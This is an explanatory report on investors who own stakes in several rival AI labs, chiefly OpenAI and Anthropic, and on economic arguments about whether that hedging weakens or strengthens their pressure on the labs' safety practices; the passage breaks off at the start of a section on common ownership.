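# Investors who back several rival AI labs, and what that does to their influence over safety

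## Who owns stakes in which AI labs, and why they back several

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet cover the cost of the computing power they need from sales, which fall far short of it, so they have raised money from hundreds of outside investors, many of whom have backed both. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of OpenAI and part of Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it.

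A "hedged investor" is one that owns stakes in two or more competing labs, or that owns a stake in one lab and builds rival models itself. If one lab fails, or the investor's own models do, the investor still owns part of a competitor that may succeed.

Investors' stakes in rival labs matter for AI safety because owners are among the few outsiders who can sometimes change how a company behaves. An investor might ask a lab to test a model more thoroughly before release, delay the release, limit what customers may do with the model, guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft, or let outside evaluators in. What else the investor owns may affect whether it would make such a request and whether the lab would have to comply.

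### What an investor gets for its money

An equity stake is a share of a company's ownership. Someone who holds 10 percent of the shares has a claim to a tenth of whatever the company pays its owners or sells for, and normally casts a tenth of the votes when shareholders elect directors. A company can also issue shares that give holders a financial claim but no votes, as Anthropic did for its largest backers.

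An investor's stake in a lab can shrink or grow even when no one sells shares. When a lab issues new shares to raise money, existing owners who don't buy any end up with a smaller fraction of a company that has more cash. A stake can grow through a convertible note, which is a loan that the lender may later exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. A lender can therefore become a large owner years after handing over the money. Amazon lent Anthropic money in this form in 2023 and 2024, and Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the conversion prices as about $2.09 and $5.05 a share. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026.

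A venture-capital firm raises money from clients and invests it in young companies solely for the shares. A strategic investor also invests to sell the lab chips or cloud services, or to resell the lab's models to its own customers. The main strategic investors are Nvidia, which makes the chips, and the hyperscalers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run cloud data centers on the largest scale.

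Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic is typical. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain commercial milestones. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, AWS, which is at least four times the most Amazon would invest under the deal. Amazon's customers can buy Claude through their AWS accounts. Anthropic's engineers also talk almost daily with Amazon's chip designers, who use what they learn to improve the next generation of Trainium chips, which Amazon can sell to other customers.

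The sums had grown further by the time Anthropic listed on the stock exchange. *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes its figures from the prospectus, the document in which a company going public must describe its business and its risks. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing capacity between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11 percent in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on those sales and can see Anthropic's prices and terms. Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

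Microsoft's position in OpenAI is similar. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the three months to September 30, 2026, about 11 percent of the company's total. That is not far short of the $11.9 billion that Microsoft had paid into OpenAI in total by June 2026. Microsoft has to cover the high cost of running data centers out of that revenue. Still, a company in this position has at least two interests in the lab, as an owner and as a supplier, and the supplier does better whenever the lab trains and sells more.

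### The overlapping stakes in December 2026

The figures for Anthropic are the firmest, because the company had to publish them. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. From that day, according to Lichtenberg, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. At $83 a share, those holdings were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion at the listing. Amazon's $161 billion is nearer 11 percent of the $1.5 trillion at which the press valued Anthropic, presumably because that valuation includes shares that employees and noteholders have yet to receive. Amazon would own 23.6 percent if it converted its remaining notes.

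Google's $10 billion was part of a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen buyers alongside the public offering. Chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, bought $26 billion of shares in the placement. Nvidia bought another $10 billion, Technopolis News reported, which leaves $6 billion for Microsoft and four chip companies together. Microsoft and Nvidia were already owners. In late 2025, Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia committed $10 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

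OpenAI was still a private company in December 2026, so outsiders had to work out most of its ownership from announcements. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, did so in March by dividing each investor's money by the lab's valuation at the time, though he warns that his numbers are rough. Amazon had just agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion "when certain conditions are met." At a valuation of $850 billion, the initial $15 billion buys about 1.8 percent of the company, and the full $50 billion about 5.9 percent.

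Microsoft probably owns somewhat less than 27 percent of OpenAI as of December 2026. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) finds the same percentage in Microsoft's filing for the quarter to March 31, 2026. Siegler estimates 23 percent, assuming that Microsoft bought little or nothing in the funding round of early 2026. In its annual report to June 2026, Microsoft said its share had fallen during the year because of both the reorganization and later funding. CentrumXP, a Polish trade site that covered that report, still gives 27 percent, but alongside the $135 billion valuation from October 2025, so both numbers may be out of date.

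| Investor | Lab | Money | Share of the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (builds the MAI models) | OpenAI | $13 billion committed, $11.9 billion of it paid by June 2026 | About 27% in March 2026 by Microsoft's filing; 23% by Siegler's estimate |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $5 billion committed in late 2025, plus an unknown part of the November 2026 placement | 1.3% in March 2026 (Siegler's estimate) |
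| Microsoft | Mistral | A small convertible investment in 2024 | No figure |
| Amazon (builds the Nova models) | Anthropic | About $18 billion by November 2026 | 14.6% at the listing; 23.6% if all notes converted |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $15 billion in early 2026, with $35 billion more on conditions | 1.8%, rising to 5.9% (Siegler's estimate) |
| Google (builds the Gemini models) | Anthropic | About $33 billion by November 2026 | 13.4% at the listing |
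| Nvidia (sells chips to the labs) | OpenAI | $30 billion in early 2026, after a much smaller sum in 2024 | About 4% (Siegler's estimate) |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10 billion committed in late 2025 and $10 billion in November 2026 | 2.6% in March 2026 (Siegler's estimate); the November purchase adds about 0.9 points |

Mistral is a French lab whose models Microsoft also resells. The table includes it for completeness, since Mistral probably doesn't affect Microsoft's behavior.

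Most of these investors have much more in one lab than in the other. Amazon's shares in Anthropic are worth roughly ten times the first $15 billion it put into OpenAI, and Microsoft favors OpenAI about as heavily. Only Nvidia is close to balanced between the two. Google hedges its stake in Anthropic with its own AI business. One widely reprinted article lists Google among the companies with stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Siegler's account of OpenAI's owners doesn't include Google, and the article's wording is probably imprecise.

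### How venture firms came to back rivals

Venture-capital firms used to avoid backing rival companies. *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how a firm would pick one company in a new field, buy a large stake, take a seat on the board and give advice. When Facebook went public in 2012, Accel Partners owned 11.4 percent of it and an Accel partner, Jim Breyer, was a director. Benchmark Capital Partners owned 11 percent of Uber at its listing in 2019 and also had a partner on the board. Investing in a direct competitor counted as a conflict of interest, since a director hears a company's plans long before its rivals do.

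Sound Ventures, the Hollywood talent manager Guy Oseary's firm, was an early exception to the custom that investors don't back rivals. It had already invested in OpenAI when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pitched his company to Oseary around 2023. Sound Ventures asked Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for permission to back both companies, and both agreed.

Three years later, few firms seem to have felt the need to ask. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (February 2026) still treated the practice as news, calling it "once taboo in startup land." Its examples were the prominent firms Sequoia Capital, which had first backed OpenAI in 2021, and Altimeter Capital, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever. Both were about to invest in Anthropic. In the run-up to Anthropic's listing, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported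 that PitchBook, which tracks private investment, had counted at least 95 investors with money in both labs. Founders Fund and Coatue Management were also among them.

Some of the 95 bought their shares from employees or earlier investors on the secondary market and never negotiated with the labs. No one would expect such buyers to influence a lab's testing policy, whether or not they also owned shares in a competitor. The overlap among the leading firms is more informative. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list from October 2026, covers Anthropic's funding rounds and the firms that led them. ICONIQ Capital led or co-led two of the largest and also invests in OpenAI. Coatue, Sequoia and Altimeter, all OpenAI shareholders, were among the leaders of the last private round.

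That round also shows how small the stakes have become. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so all the buyers together got less than 7 percent of the company. If Coatue, Sequoia and Altimeter had split the entire round equally, each would have received a little over 2 percent, about a fifth of Accel's stake in Facebook. The three bought only part of the round, so their share from it must be smaller.

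Venture investors in AI labs have given up large stakes as well as exclusivity, and most go without the board seat that a large stake used to bring. Anthropic does have a venture investor on its board, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, which led a $450 million round in 2023, when the company's valuation was still low enough for a venture firm's money to matter. Smaller stakes make the effect of backing rivals hard to isolate, because an investor with 1 percent of a lab might have little say even if it owned nothing else in the industry.

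### Why they do it

Venture investors most readily explain backing several labs by saying that nobody knows which will win. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told the Times that few large funds want to say "We missed both." Picking winners early has been hard. More than 20 firms turned Anthropic down in its early days, according to Anjney Midha, who did invest. The labs' ranking also keeps changing. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that the contest is now between Anthropic and Google, with OpenAI short of capital and earning $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to Anthropic's $17 billion. OpenAI may well prove it wrong, but if it is right, a fund that chose OpenAI alone because ChatGPT was the most famous product has no stake in either leader.

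Investors can reduce their risk by backing rival labs. Suppose two labs are each valued at $1 trillion, and one will end up worth $3 trillion and the other nothing, with even odds on which one wins. A fund that puts $1 billion into one lab ends up with either $3 billion or nothing. If it puts $500 million into each, it ends up with $1.5 billion whichever lab wins. The average result is the same, but the fund no longer bears any risk or has a financial reason to prefer either lab.

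The labs helped end the norm against backing rivals, because they needed more money than any set of loyal backers could supply. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before its listing and Uber roughly $20 billion. Anthropic raised more than $130 billion from about 300 investors before it went public, and OpenAI has raised more than $180 billion from about 230. Anthropic then raised another $107 billion from its public offering and the private placement. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases of computing capacity and infrastructure at $417 billion. To keep up, Menlo Ventures pooled many small investors into a single $750 million fund in 2024 so that it could put more into Anthropic, and Thrive Capital did much the same for OpenAI. Only a limited number of investors can write checks of this size, and a lab that refused money from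 everyone who had backed its competitor would have had to turn away many of them.

Chip and cloud companies have a plainer motive for backing several labs. Every lab is a customer, so part of what a supplier invests comes back as orders. When Amazon invested in OpenAI, OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS, and to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. (Capacity here means the electricity a data center draws, and two gigawatts is about what two large nuclear reactors produce.) AWS also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for running teams of AI agents. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned OpenAI's large commitment to Amazon's chips before the opportunity to invest.

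A company can sell to every lab without owning part of each. Anthropic's announcement of its May 2026 funding round, published by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an Anthropic investor, lists suppliers of computing capacity including Amazon, Google and SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude. It also describes Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds. Cloud companies want to offer rival models because their customers like to choose. Microsoft offers more than 11,000 models through its Foundry service, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was still promoting model choice to investors in July 2026, when he told them that for a business "models are an input," as Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. A business that thinks of models as inputs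 has no strong reason to buy from only one maker.

Another motive is insurance. The commentator Siegler calls the technology companies' stakes "clear hedges" against the failure of their own AI work. Executives don't describe them that way in their announcements, but the description fits Microsoft and Amazon fairly well. Microsoft introduced MAI-1 preview, its first foundation model trained entirely in-house, only in the fall of 2025, and Pejic notes that both companies still work heavily with other firms' models. If Amazon's Nova and Microsoft's MAI models never catch up, the companies' stakes in other labs will offset some of the loss.

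Google's case is harder to interpret because its own model, Gemini, is a strong competitor. The Anthropic stake gives Google modest insurance against losing to Anthropic. For each dollar of value that moves from Gemini to Anthropic, Google loses a dollar and gets back 13.4 cents through its shares, plus whatever it earns from renting chips to Anthropic. Google would still much prefer Gemini to win.

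Safety hardly figures among these reasons. Amazon's April announcement mentions the two companies' shared commitment to "responsible AI development" in only half a sentence, after rapid innovation. Investors could still come to care about safety once they own the shares, even if it wasn't why they bought them.

### Wanting a safer lab and being able to get one

Whether an investor will improve a lab's safety practices depends on its incentive and its power. It has the incentive if it would benefit from the lab taking more care, and the power if it could get the lab to do so. Arguments about hedging often conflate the two.

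Suppose that Anthropic is considering whether to hold a new model back for three months of extra testing. The delay will lose it some customers and will lower the chance of a serious accident. What the investor stands to gain or lose is

s₁ΔV₁ + s₂ΔV₂ + ΔB

where s₁ and s₂ are its shares of the two labs, ΔV₁ and ΔV₂ are the changes that the delay makes to the labs' values, with the accidents it may prevent counted in, and ΔB is the change in the investor's other business, such as cloud sales or its own models. If the total is positive, the investor has an incentive to ask for the delay. If it is negative, the investor has an incentive to argue against it. An incentive to use influence is not the same as an incentive to use it for safety.

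This example uses figures from the table and leaves out accidents and ΔB for now. If the delay moved $10 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon would lose $1.46 billion on its Anthropic shares and gain $180 million on its OpenAI shares, or $590 million once it had paid in the full $50 billion. Amazon would therefore mind the delay almost as much as an investor with no OpenAI shares. Nvidia, with about 4 percent of OpenAI and perhaps 3 percent of Anthropic, would lose about $300 million and gain about $400 million, so the delay would hardly matter to it. Most of the 95 shared investors have holdings too small or too private for anyone to calculate this, but those that split their money evenly should be in a position closer to Nvidia's than to Amazon's.

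The answer depends on what causes ΔV₂, the change in the second lab's value. A delay at one lab sends customers to the other, which raises the other's value. A disaster at one lab might do the same, or it might frighten customers and governments away from the whole industry. In that case both labs would lose value, and owning both would not protect the investor. Much of the disagreement about hedged investors is about which of these outcomes to expect.

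The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to its power over a lab. Economists distinguish voice, which is speaking or voting from inside a company, from exit, which is selling the shares or refusing further money. Either can give an investor leverage, the ability to change what a lab does by a vote, a threat or an offer. Amazon's $161 billion of Anthropic stock carries no vote. Anthropic told regulators in November 2026 that the holders of its non-voting shares are "primarily strategic business partners." Spark Capital has far less money in the company but has a partner on the board. But Amazon also runs data centers on which Anthropic trains its models, and a supplier can influence a company in ways that a shareholder cannot.

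Backing several labs could therefore change an investor's incentive to demand safety, its power to do so, or both, possibly in opposite directions. There are three competing views of the effect. The dilution view is that it weakens both the incentive and the power to demand safety from any one lab. The common-owner view is that an investor in several labs has more reason than a single-lab investor to prevent harms that would hurt them all. The insulation view is that investors mostly use their influence for commercial ends, so weaker influence does not harm safety and may even protect it.

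## The view that spreading bets weakens pressure on each lab

The dilution view rests on a problem in every company with many owners. Somebody has to pay for monitoring the managers, but all the owners benefit. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1986 that a small shareholder may have no reason to monitor, because it bears the whole cost and gets only its own fraction of the gain. A large shareholder gets enough of the gain to make the effort worthwhile. Economists say that the small owners free-ride, meaning that each leaves the work to the others.

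An investor who spreads money over several companies owns a smaller share of each. The investor bears less risk but has less reason to watch any one company, a trade-off that Anat Admati, Paul Pfleiderer and Josef Zechner studied in 1994. In *Governance Under Common Ownership* (2019), Edmans, Levit and Reilly call this view the conventional wisdom but argue that it is often wrong.

### Who pays for oversight

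Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion. That is realistic, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in late November 2026. The other numbers in this example are invented. For $20 million, an investor can hire specialists to review the lab's testing and press the managers to fix the problems the specialists find. This cuts 2 percentage points off the chance of a failure that would cost the lab $200 billion.

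The oversight is then worth $4 billion to the owners as a group, 200 times its cost. An owner of 1 percent gets $40 million of that and should pay for the oversight. An owner of 0.5 percent gets $20 million and breaks even. If 300 investors, about as many as Anthropic had before its listing, owned equal shares of the lab, each would gain about $13 million and none would pay for the oversight, although all would be better off if somebody did.

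Owners can avoid this problem by splitting the cost, or one of them may have a large enough stake to justify paying it alone. An investor with 14.6 percent of such a lab, Amazon's share of Anthropic, would gain $584 million. If Amazon doesn't press Anthropic on safety, free-riding is probably not the reason. The free-riding argument fits the venture firms better, since most of them own at most one or two percent.

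Anthropic's listing has added many more small owners. The company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for individual buyers, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). None of these buyers will find it worthwhile to spend $20 million on a review of Claude's testing.

So far this argument is about the size of a stake, not rivalry. A fund that split its money between an AI lab and a copper mine would have just as little reason to watch the lab.

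### When a rival gains what the lab loses

Rivalry matters because of a failure's spillover, the change it makes to the value of competing labs, which may gain the failed lab's customers or share its loss of trust. An investor that owns a fraction s₁ of the lab it oversees and a fraction s₂ of the rival can expect to gain

0.02 × (s₁ × $200 billion + s₂ × S)

from the $20 million of oversight. S is what the failure would cost the rival, and it is negative if the rival would gain. The table gives the result for two labs of equal size.

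| Investor's holdings | Rival would gain $100 billion | Rival unaffected | Rival would lose $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of one lab | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| 0.5% of each lab | $10 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| 1% of each lab | $20 million | $40 million | $50 million |

Preventing the failure saves the investor with 0.5 percent of each lab $20 million at the lab that would have failed. If the rival would have picked up half of the $200 billion, prevention also costs the investor $10 million at the rival, so its net gain is $10 million and it doesn't pay for the oversight. If the rival would have lost $50 billion as well, the oversight is worth $25 million and the investor pays for it. Since the investor, the labs and the price of oversight are the same in both cases, its decision depends on whether the failure would help or hurt the rival.

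An investor that splits a fixed sum between two labs has less reason to oversee either, mainly because it owns half as much of each. Its incentive would match the single-lab investor's $40 million only if the failure also cost the rival the full $200 billion. The bottom row of the table shows an investor that instead keeps its 1 percent of one lab and buys 1 percent of the other with new money. That investor has as much reason to act as before if the failure would not affect the rival, and more if the rival would suffer. A venture firm that holds OpenAI shares in an old fund and raises a new fund to buy Anthropic shares is in this position.

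For Amazon, the offset is small. Preventing the loss at Anthropic would save Amazon $584 million. Even if OpenAI would have gained half of what Anthropic lost, Amazon would give up only $36 million on its 1.8 percent stake in OpenAI.

Google's position is very different because it owns all of the competing business. Preventing the failure is worth $536 million to Google through its 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic. But if Google's own AI business stood to gain the $100 billion, preventing the failure would also cost Google $2 billion in expected gains. If Google expected to gain more than $26.8 billion from Anthropic's failure, its shareholders would do better if it left Anthropic's testing alone. Google also has a reason to want Anthropic to avoid failure, because Anthropic is one of its largest cloud customers and might not be able to pay if it were badly damaged. Still, building a competing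 model weakens an investor's incentive to prevent a failure far more than owning a few percent of another lab does.

All of these calculations leave out harm to people who own no part of either lab. That harm reduces shareholders' returns only if courts, regulators or customers penalize the lab for it.

### Boards and confidential plans

An investor can't object to what a lab is doing without knowing about it. Outsiders seldom hear when a lab cuts testing short or overrules its safety staff. Venture investors used to be well placed to find out, because start-ups confided in them. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026) explains that a stake in a competitor therefore "invites awkward conversations." WIRED found in June 2026 that about 42 percent of OpenAI's investors had also backed Anthropic.

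Anticipating this, Sam Altman of OpenAI gave investors a list in 2024 of competitors he didn't want them to back, according to Deep News' *Capital Shows No Allegiance*, which draws on reporting by the technology site TechCrunch. The list included Elon Musk's xAI and two labs started by former OpenAI staff, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Altman later denied that OpenAI would shut investors out of future funding rounds for backing a competitor. But by his account, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told investors they would stop receiving OpenAI's confidential business information if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors.

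A passive investor owns shares and leaves the running of the company to others. Someone who takes a board seat or advises the managers is presumably not passive. Under Altman's rule, a fund could buy a passive stake in Anthropic and keep seeing OpenAI's plans, but it would lose that access if it took an active role in Anthropic. The restriction is fairly mild, but it still supports the dilution view, because an investor in two labs can press one from the inside but must either stay passive at the other or go without seeing its plans.

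Investors seem to have accepted this bargain, and one said, according to Deep News, that people no longer see much harm in backing both labs as long as the firm has no board seat. As of February 2026, some firms had still backed only one of the two, including Andreessen Horowitz (OpenAI) and Menlo Ventures (Anthropic). If spreading bets does weaken pressure on each lab, firms like these should be more demanding owners than those that back both.

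BlackRock, the asset manager, has had a senior executive on OpenAI's board while funds affiliated with it invested in Anthropic. OpenAI (2025) announced in January 2025 that Adebayo Ogunlesi, who runs Global Infrastructure Partners and is a senior managing director at BlackRock, had joined its board. He was still on the board in February 2026, Deep News reported, when the BlackRock-affiliated funds took part in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round. OpenAI evidently didn't regard this as disqualifying. In October 2026 it was in talks with BlackRock about new money, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026).

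The case shows that a stake in a rival doesn't always keep an investor's people off a lab's board, but it is weaker evidence that the investor has any influence there. A director must act in the interests of the company whose board he sits on, and may not pass its plans to his employer's fund managers. So although Ogunlesi's seat gives OpenAI an expert in financing data centers, it doesn't let BlackRock's funds compare the two labs' safety work.

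Exclusion probably changes little for most of the shared investors, whose stakes are too small to earn a board seat anyway. Only the few firms that could have had a seat, or at least regular private briefings, lose something.

### A lab with other backers can refuse

A fund might offer a lab $1 billion on condition that outside evaluators may examine each model before release. If the lab can get the same amount from an investor who sets no conditions, it can turn the fund down without losing any funding. The fund's leverage is limited by how hard its money is to replace. In Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026, $1 billion was about 1.5 percent of the total.

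Several signs suggest that the labs have had the upper hand. OpenAI set the price when it approached BlackRock and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX for $30 billion, Stanciuc reports. Several venture firms declined to tell WIRED why they had backed both labs, and a few investors would speak only anonymously, to avoid jeopardizing relationships in the industry. The anonymous investors' caution suggests that they don't expect to dictate terms.

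Anthropic's listing is another example. Some of its investors thought the $1.5 trillion valuation it hoped for was unrealistic, and one suggested something closer to $1 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 a share, then priced the shares above it, at $83 (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). If investors can't persuade a lab to lower its price, they may also struggle to persuade it to spend three more months on testing.

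The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as showing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before the listing. An investor's threat to withhold new money would therefore have had little force. Such a threat might have more force in a few years, since Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

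OpenAI was in a weaker position. Deutscher reports that investors sent it $11 billion on November 6, 2026, with up to $9 billion more to follow. If this was the round that OpenAI had discussed with BlackRock and MGX, it fell at least $10 billion short of its target. OpenAI also had more than $665 billion in chip and data-center commitments in July. Pejic describes the company as caught in a "down-round trap." A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower price than the last buyers paid, which reduces the paper wealth of existing shareholders, including staff.

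A company in that position can't easily replace a backer that can offer tens of billions of dollars. The argument that labs can refuse an investor because others are eager to take its place is therefore strong for venture firms and much weaker for Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia. It also has little to do with hedging, because a lab with hundreds of other backers can refuse an investor that funds only that lab as easily as one that also funds its rivals.

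### The threat to fund somebody else

Hedging may even help an investor bargain. A negotiator's strength depends partly on what it can do if the talks fail, which economists call its outside option. Suppose a fund with $1 billion to invest expects a profit of $300 million from one lab, $280 million from its rival and $50 million from government bonds. Walking away from the first lab costs the fund $20 million if it is free to back the rival, but $250 million if it has promised to back no competitor. The first lab therefore has much more reason to believe the fund's threat to leave when the fund is free to back the rival.

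Investors do have this freedom. OpenAI could not keep some of its investors from backing Anthropic, even though Anthropic was on Altman's 2024 list. *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026) counts at least a dozen direct investors in OpenAI among the backers of Anthropic's $30 billion round.

The reply is sound, but the threat often gives the investor less influence than it seems to. The lab loses the same $1 billion whether or not the investor is hedged, so a lab with plenty of other offers can ignore even a credible threat. An investor that would have funded the rival anyway adds no pressure by threatening to do so. By late 2026 both labs could assume that most of their large backers would also back the other.

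Hedging makes it cheaper for an investor to carry out a threat to switch labs, but it also gives the investor less reason to make one. A fund that loses only $20 million by switching is nearly indifferent between the labs, and for the same reason it may not care very much what happens at either. A threat to leave over safety also depends on the rival being at least as careful. If OpenAI believed that an investor wanted stricter testing, it would doubt that the investor would move its money to a lab that tested less.

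### How owning several firms can strengthen an investor

Edmans, Levit and Reilly show that an investor with stakes in several companies can have more influence over each, even if the companies don't compete.

In the working-paper version, Edmans and colleagues (2018) model a large investor who knows more about a company than the market does. The investor can use voice, which means working to improve the company, or exit, which means selling its shares. Selling punishes a bad manager only if it lowers the share price, and how far the price falls depends on what buyers conclude from the sale. Buyers can't be sure a sale means the company is bad, because investors sometimes sell shares in good companies to raise cash.

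Suppose a share is worth $100 if the manager does the job well and $50 if not, half of all managers do it well, and the investor needs cash half of the time. An investor that owns shares in only one company sells some when the manager has done badly, and also when it needs cash, even if the company is good. One in three of its sales is then of a good company, so buyers pay about $67, which is more than a bad company is worth. A well-run company's shares trade at $100 when the investor keeps them all and at $67 when it has to sell, for an average of $83. Doing the job well therefore raises the average price by only about $17.

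If the investor instead spreads the same money over many companies, it can sell the bad ones and keep the good ones when it needs cash. Buyers know this, so they treat any sale as proof of a bad company and pay $50. The shares the investor keeps trade at $100. A manager who does the job well now raises the price by $50, three times as much as before. Edmans and colleagues compare this to a tournament between managers, who all know that the investor will sell the worst performers first.

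The advantage depends on the bad shares alone covering the investor's need for cash, and on the investor selling at least some of them even when it doesn't need cash. If it keeps them all, buyers can no longer assume that the shares it keeps are good, and with these numbers the whole advantage disappears.

Voice works somewhat differently. An investor that neglects a company would like to sell its shares before anyone notices. If it holds only that company, it can get $67 for them, because buyers may believe it merely needed cash. If it holds many companies, it gets $50, so it has more reason to improve the company instead. But it also owns less of each company. Suppose the investor has to raise a third of its portfolio's value when it needs cash. By the paper's formulas, improving a company is then worth $75 to the investor if it holds two shares and $50 if it holds one. In this example,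 spreading the money weakens voice at each company, though it gives the investor a reason to improve two companies instead of one. Edmans and colleagues find that voice becomes stronger at each company only when the investor holds few companies and never needs to raise much cash.

A 2017 study by Kang, Luo and Na found that institutional investors oversaw companies more effectively when they held large stakes in more of them. This is some evidence that the effect exists in ordinary stock markets.

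### Whether the model fits AI labs

OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so an investor who wants to leave has to find a buyer privately, and the sale doesn't lower a public price. The closest alternative to selling is to skip the next funding round. The reasoning applies quite well to that case, and Edmans and colleagues give a similar example, in which a borrower's reputation suffers more from losing a loan if the bank had other borrowers it could have dropped. Suppose Sequoia, which has backed both labs, joined Anthropic's next sale of shares and skipped OpenAI's. Other investors would learn more from that than from the absence of a fund that only ever backed OpenAI and might have run out of money. This gives a hedged investor a power that a loyal one lacks. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, which would also make ordinary exit possible.

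A more serious difficulty is that the investor may know too little. Buyers learn from a sale only if the seller knows more than they do. Altman's rule cuts off information to investors who take an active part at a competitor, and most of the others own too little to learn much. Edmans and colleagues consider an investor whose information gets worse as it invests in more companies. If it gets bad enough, buyers learn less from share prices than they would if the investor had stayed with one company, and spreading bets loses its advantage. A stock market listing doesn't solve the problem, because the law forbids investors to trade on important information that a company hasn't made public.

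The number of labs matters too. The main model has many companies whose fortunes are unrelated, so the investor always has some bad shares to sell. An investor in OpenAI and Anthropic has only two companies, which may do well or badly together. An earlier paper by Edmans, Levit and Reilly, *Governance and Comovement Under Common Ownership*, found that owning multiple firms could strengthen or weaken the pressure on each. An investor that wants to get rid of one company's shares may also sell shares in a well-run company, so that both sales appear to come from a need for cash, and the good manager then suffers for the other's failings.

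The managers must also care about the share price. In ordinary companies they care partly because a low price can lead to a takeover or cost them their jobs. Anthropic's founders are safe from both. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a special share, and a trust with no financial interest in the company chooses most of the directors. The price still matters to the staff. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) notes that they could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. A falling price also makes it harder to hire and keep researchers. OpenAI's managers probably care more, because they have to sell new shares soon.

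Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside owners, fit the model in one way. They can't vote their shares, but they can sell them, and the shares generally gain a vote when they pass to an unrelated buyer. A large sale by either would alarm the market, but the seller would lose money on its remaining shares and might unsettle Anthropic, a customer worth more than $100 billion. Hardly any of the existing owners sold at the listing. Vonk's figures imply that they supplied about 24 million of the 980 million shares, or roughly $2 billion worth.

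Index funds can't threaten to drop a company whose managers do badly, because they buy every company in an index in fixed proportions. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects Anthropic to reach ordinary savers through such funds over time. As it does, more of its shares will belong to hedged investors who lack the ability to sell selectively, on which the whole result depends.

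Even if all the assumptions hold, the "good" manager in the model is one who makes the company more valuable. Skipping a month of testing to beat a competitor may do that, at least until something goes wrong, and in that case an investor with a credible threat to sell would reward the shortcut. Goshen and Levit (2025), in *Common Ownership and Hedge Fund Activism*, describe another way stronger owners can have unwelcome effects. They argue that investors who own many companies promote shareholder-friendly governance, which helps activist investors press managers to invest less. At an AI lab, that might mean buying fewer chips and training new models more slowly, or hiring fewer safety researchers.

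## The view that owning rivals is a reason to want all of them safer

On the common-owner view, an investor in several labs cares about the total value of its shares. A shortcut on safety that raises one lab's value may lose the investor more on its shares in the others. An investor that instead judges each lab by its own share price may reward a shortcut that helps the lab beat a competitor.

The reasoning began as a worry about prices. Rotemberg (1984), in *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance*, argued that diversified investors end up owning competing firms, and that managers who serve them will compete less hard. When one airline cuts its fares to win passengers from another, a shareholder in both gains little from the switch and loses from the lower fares.

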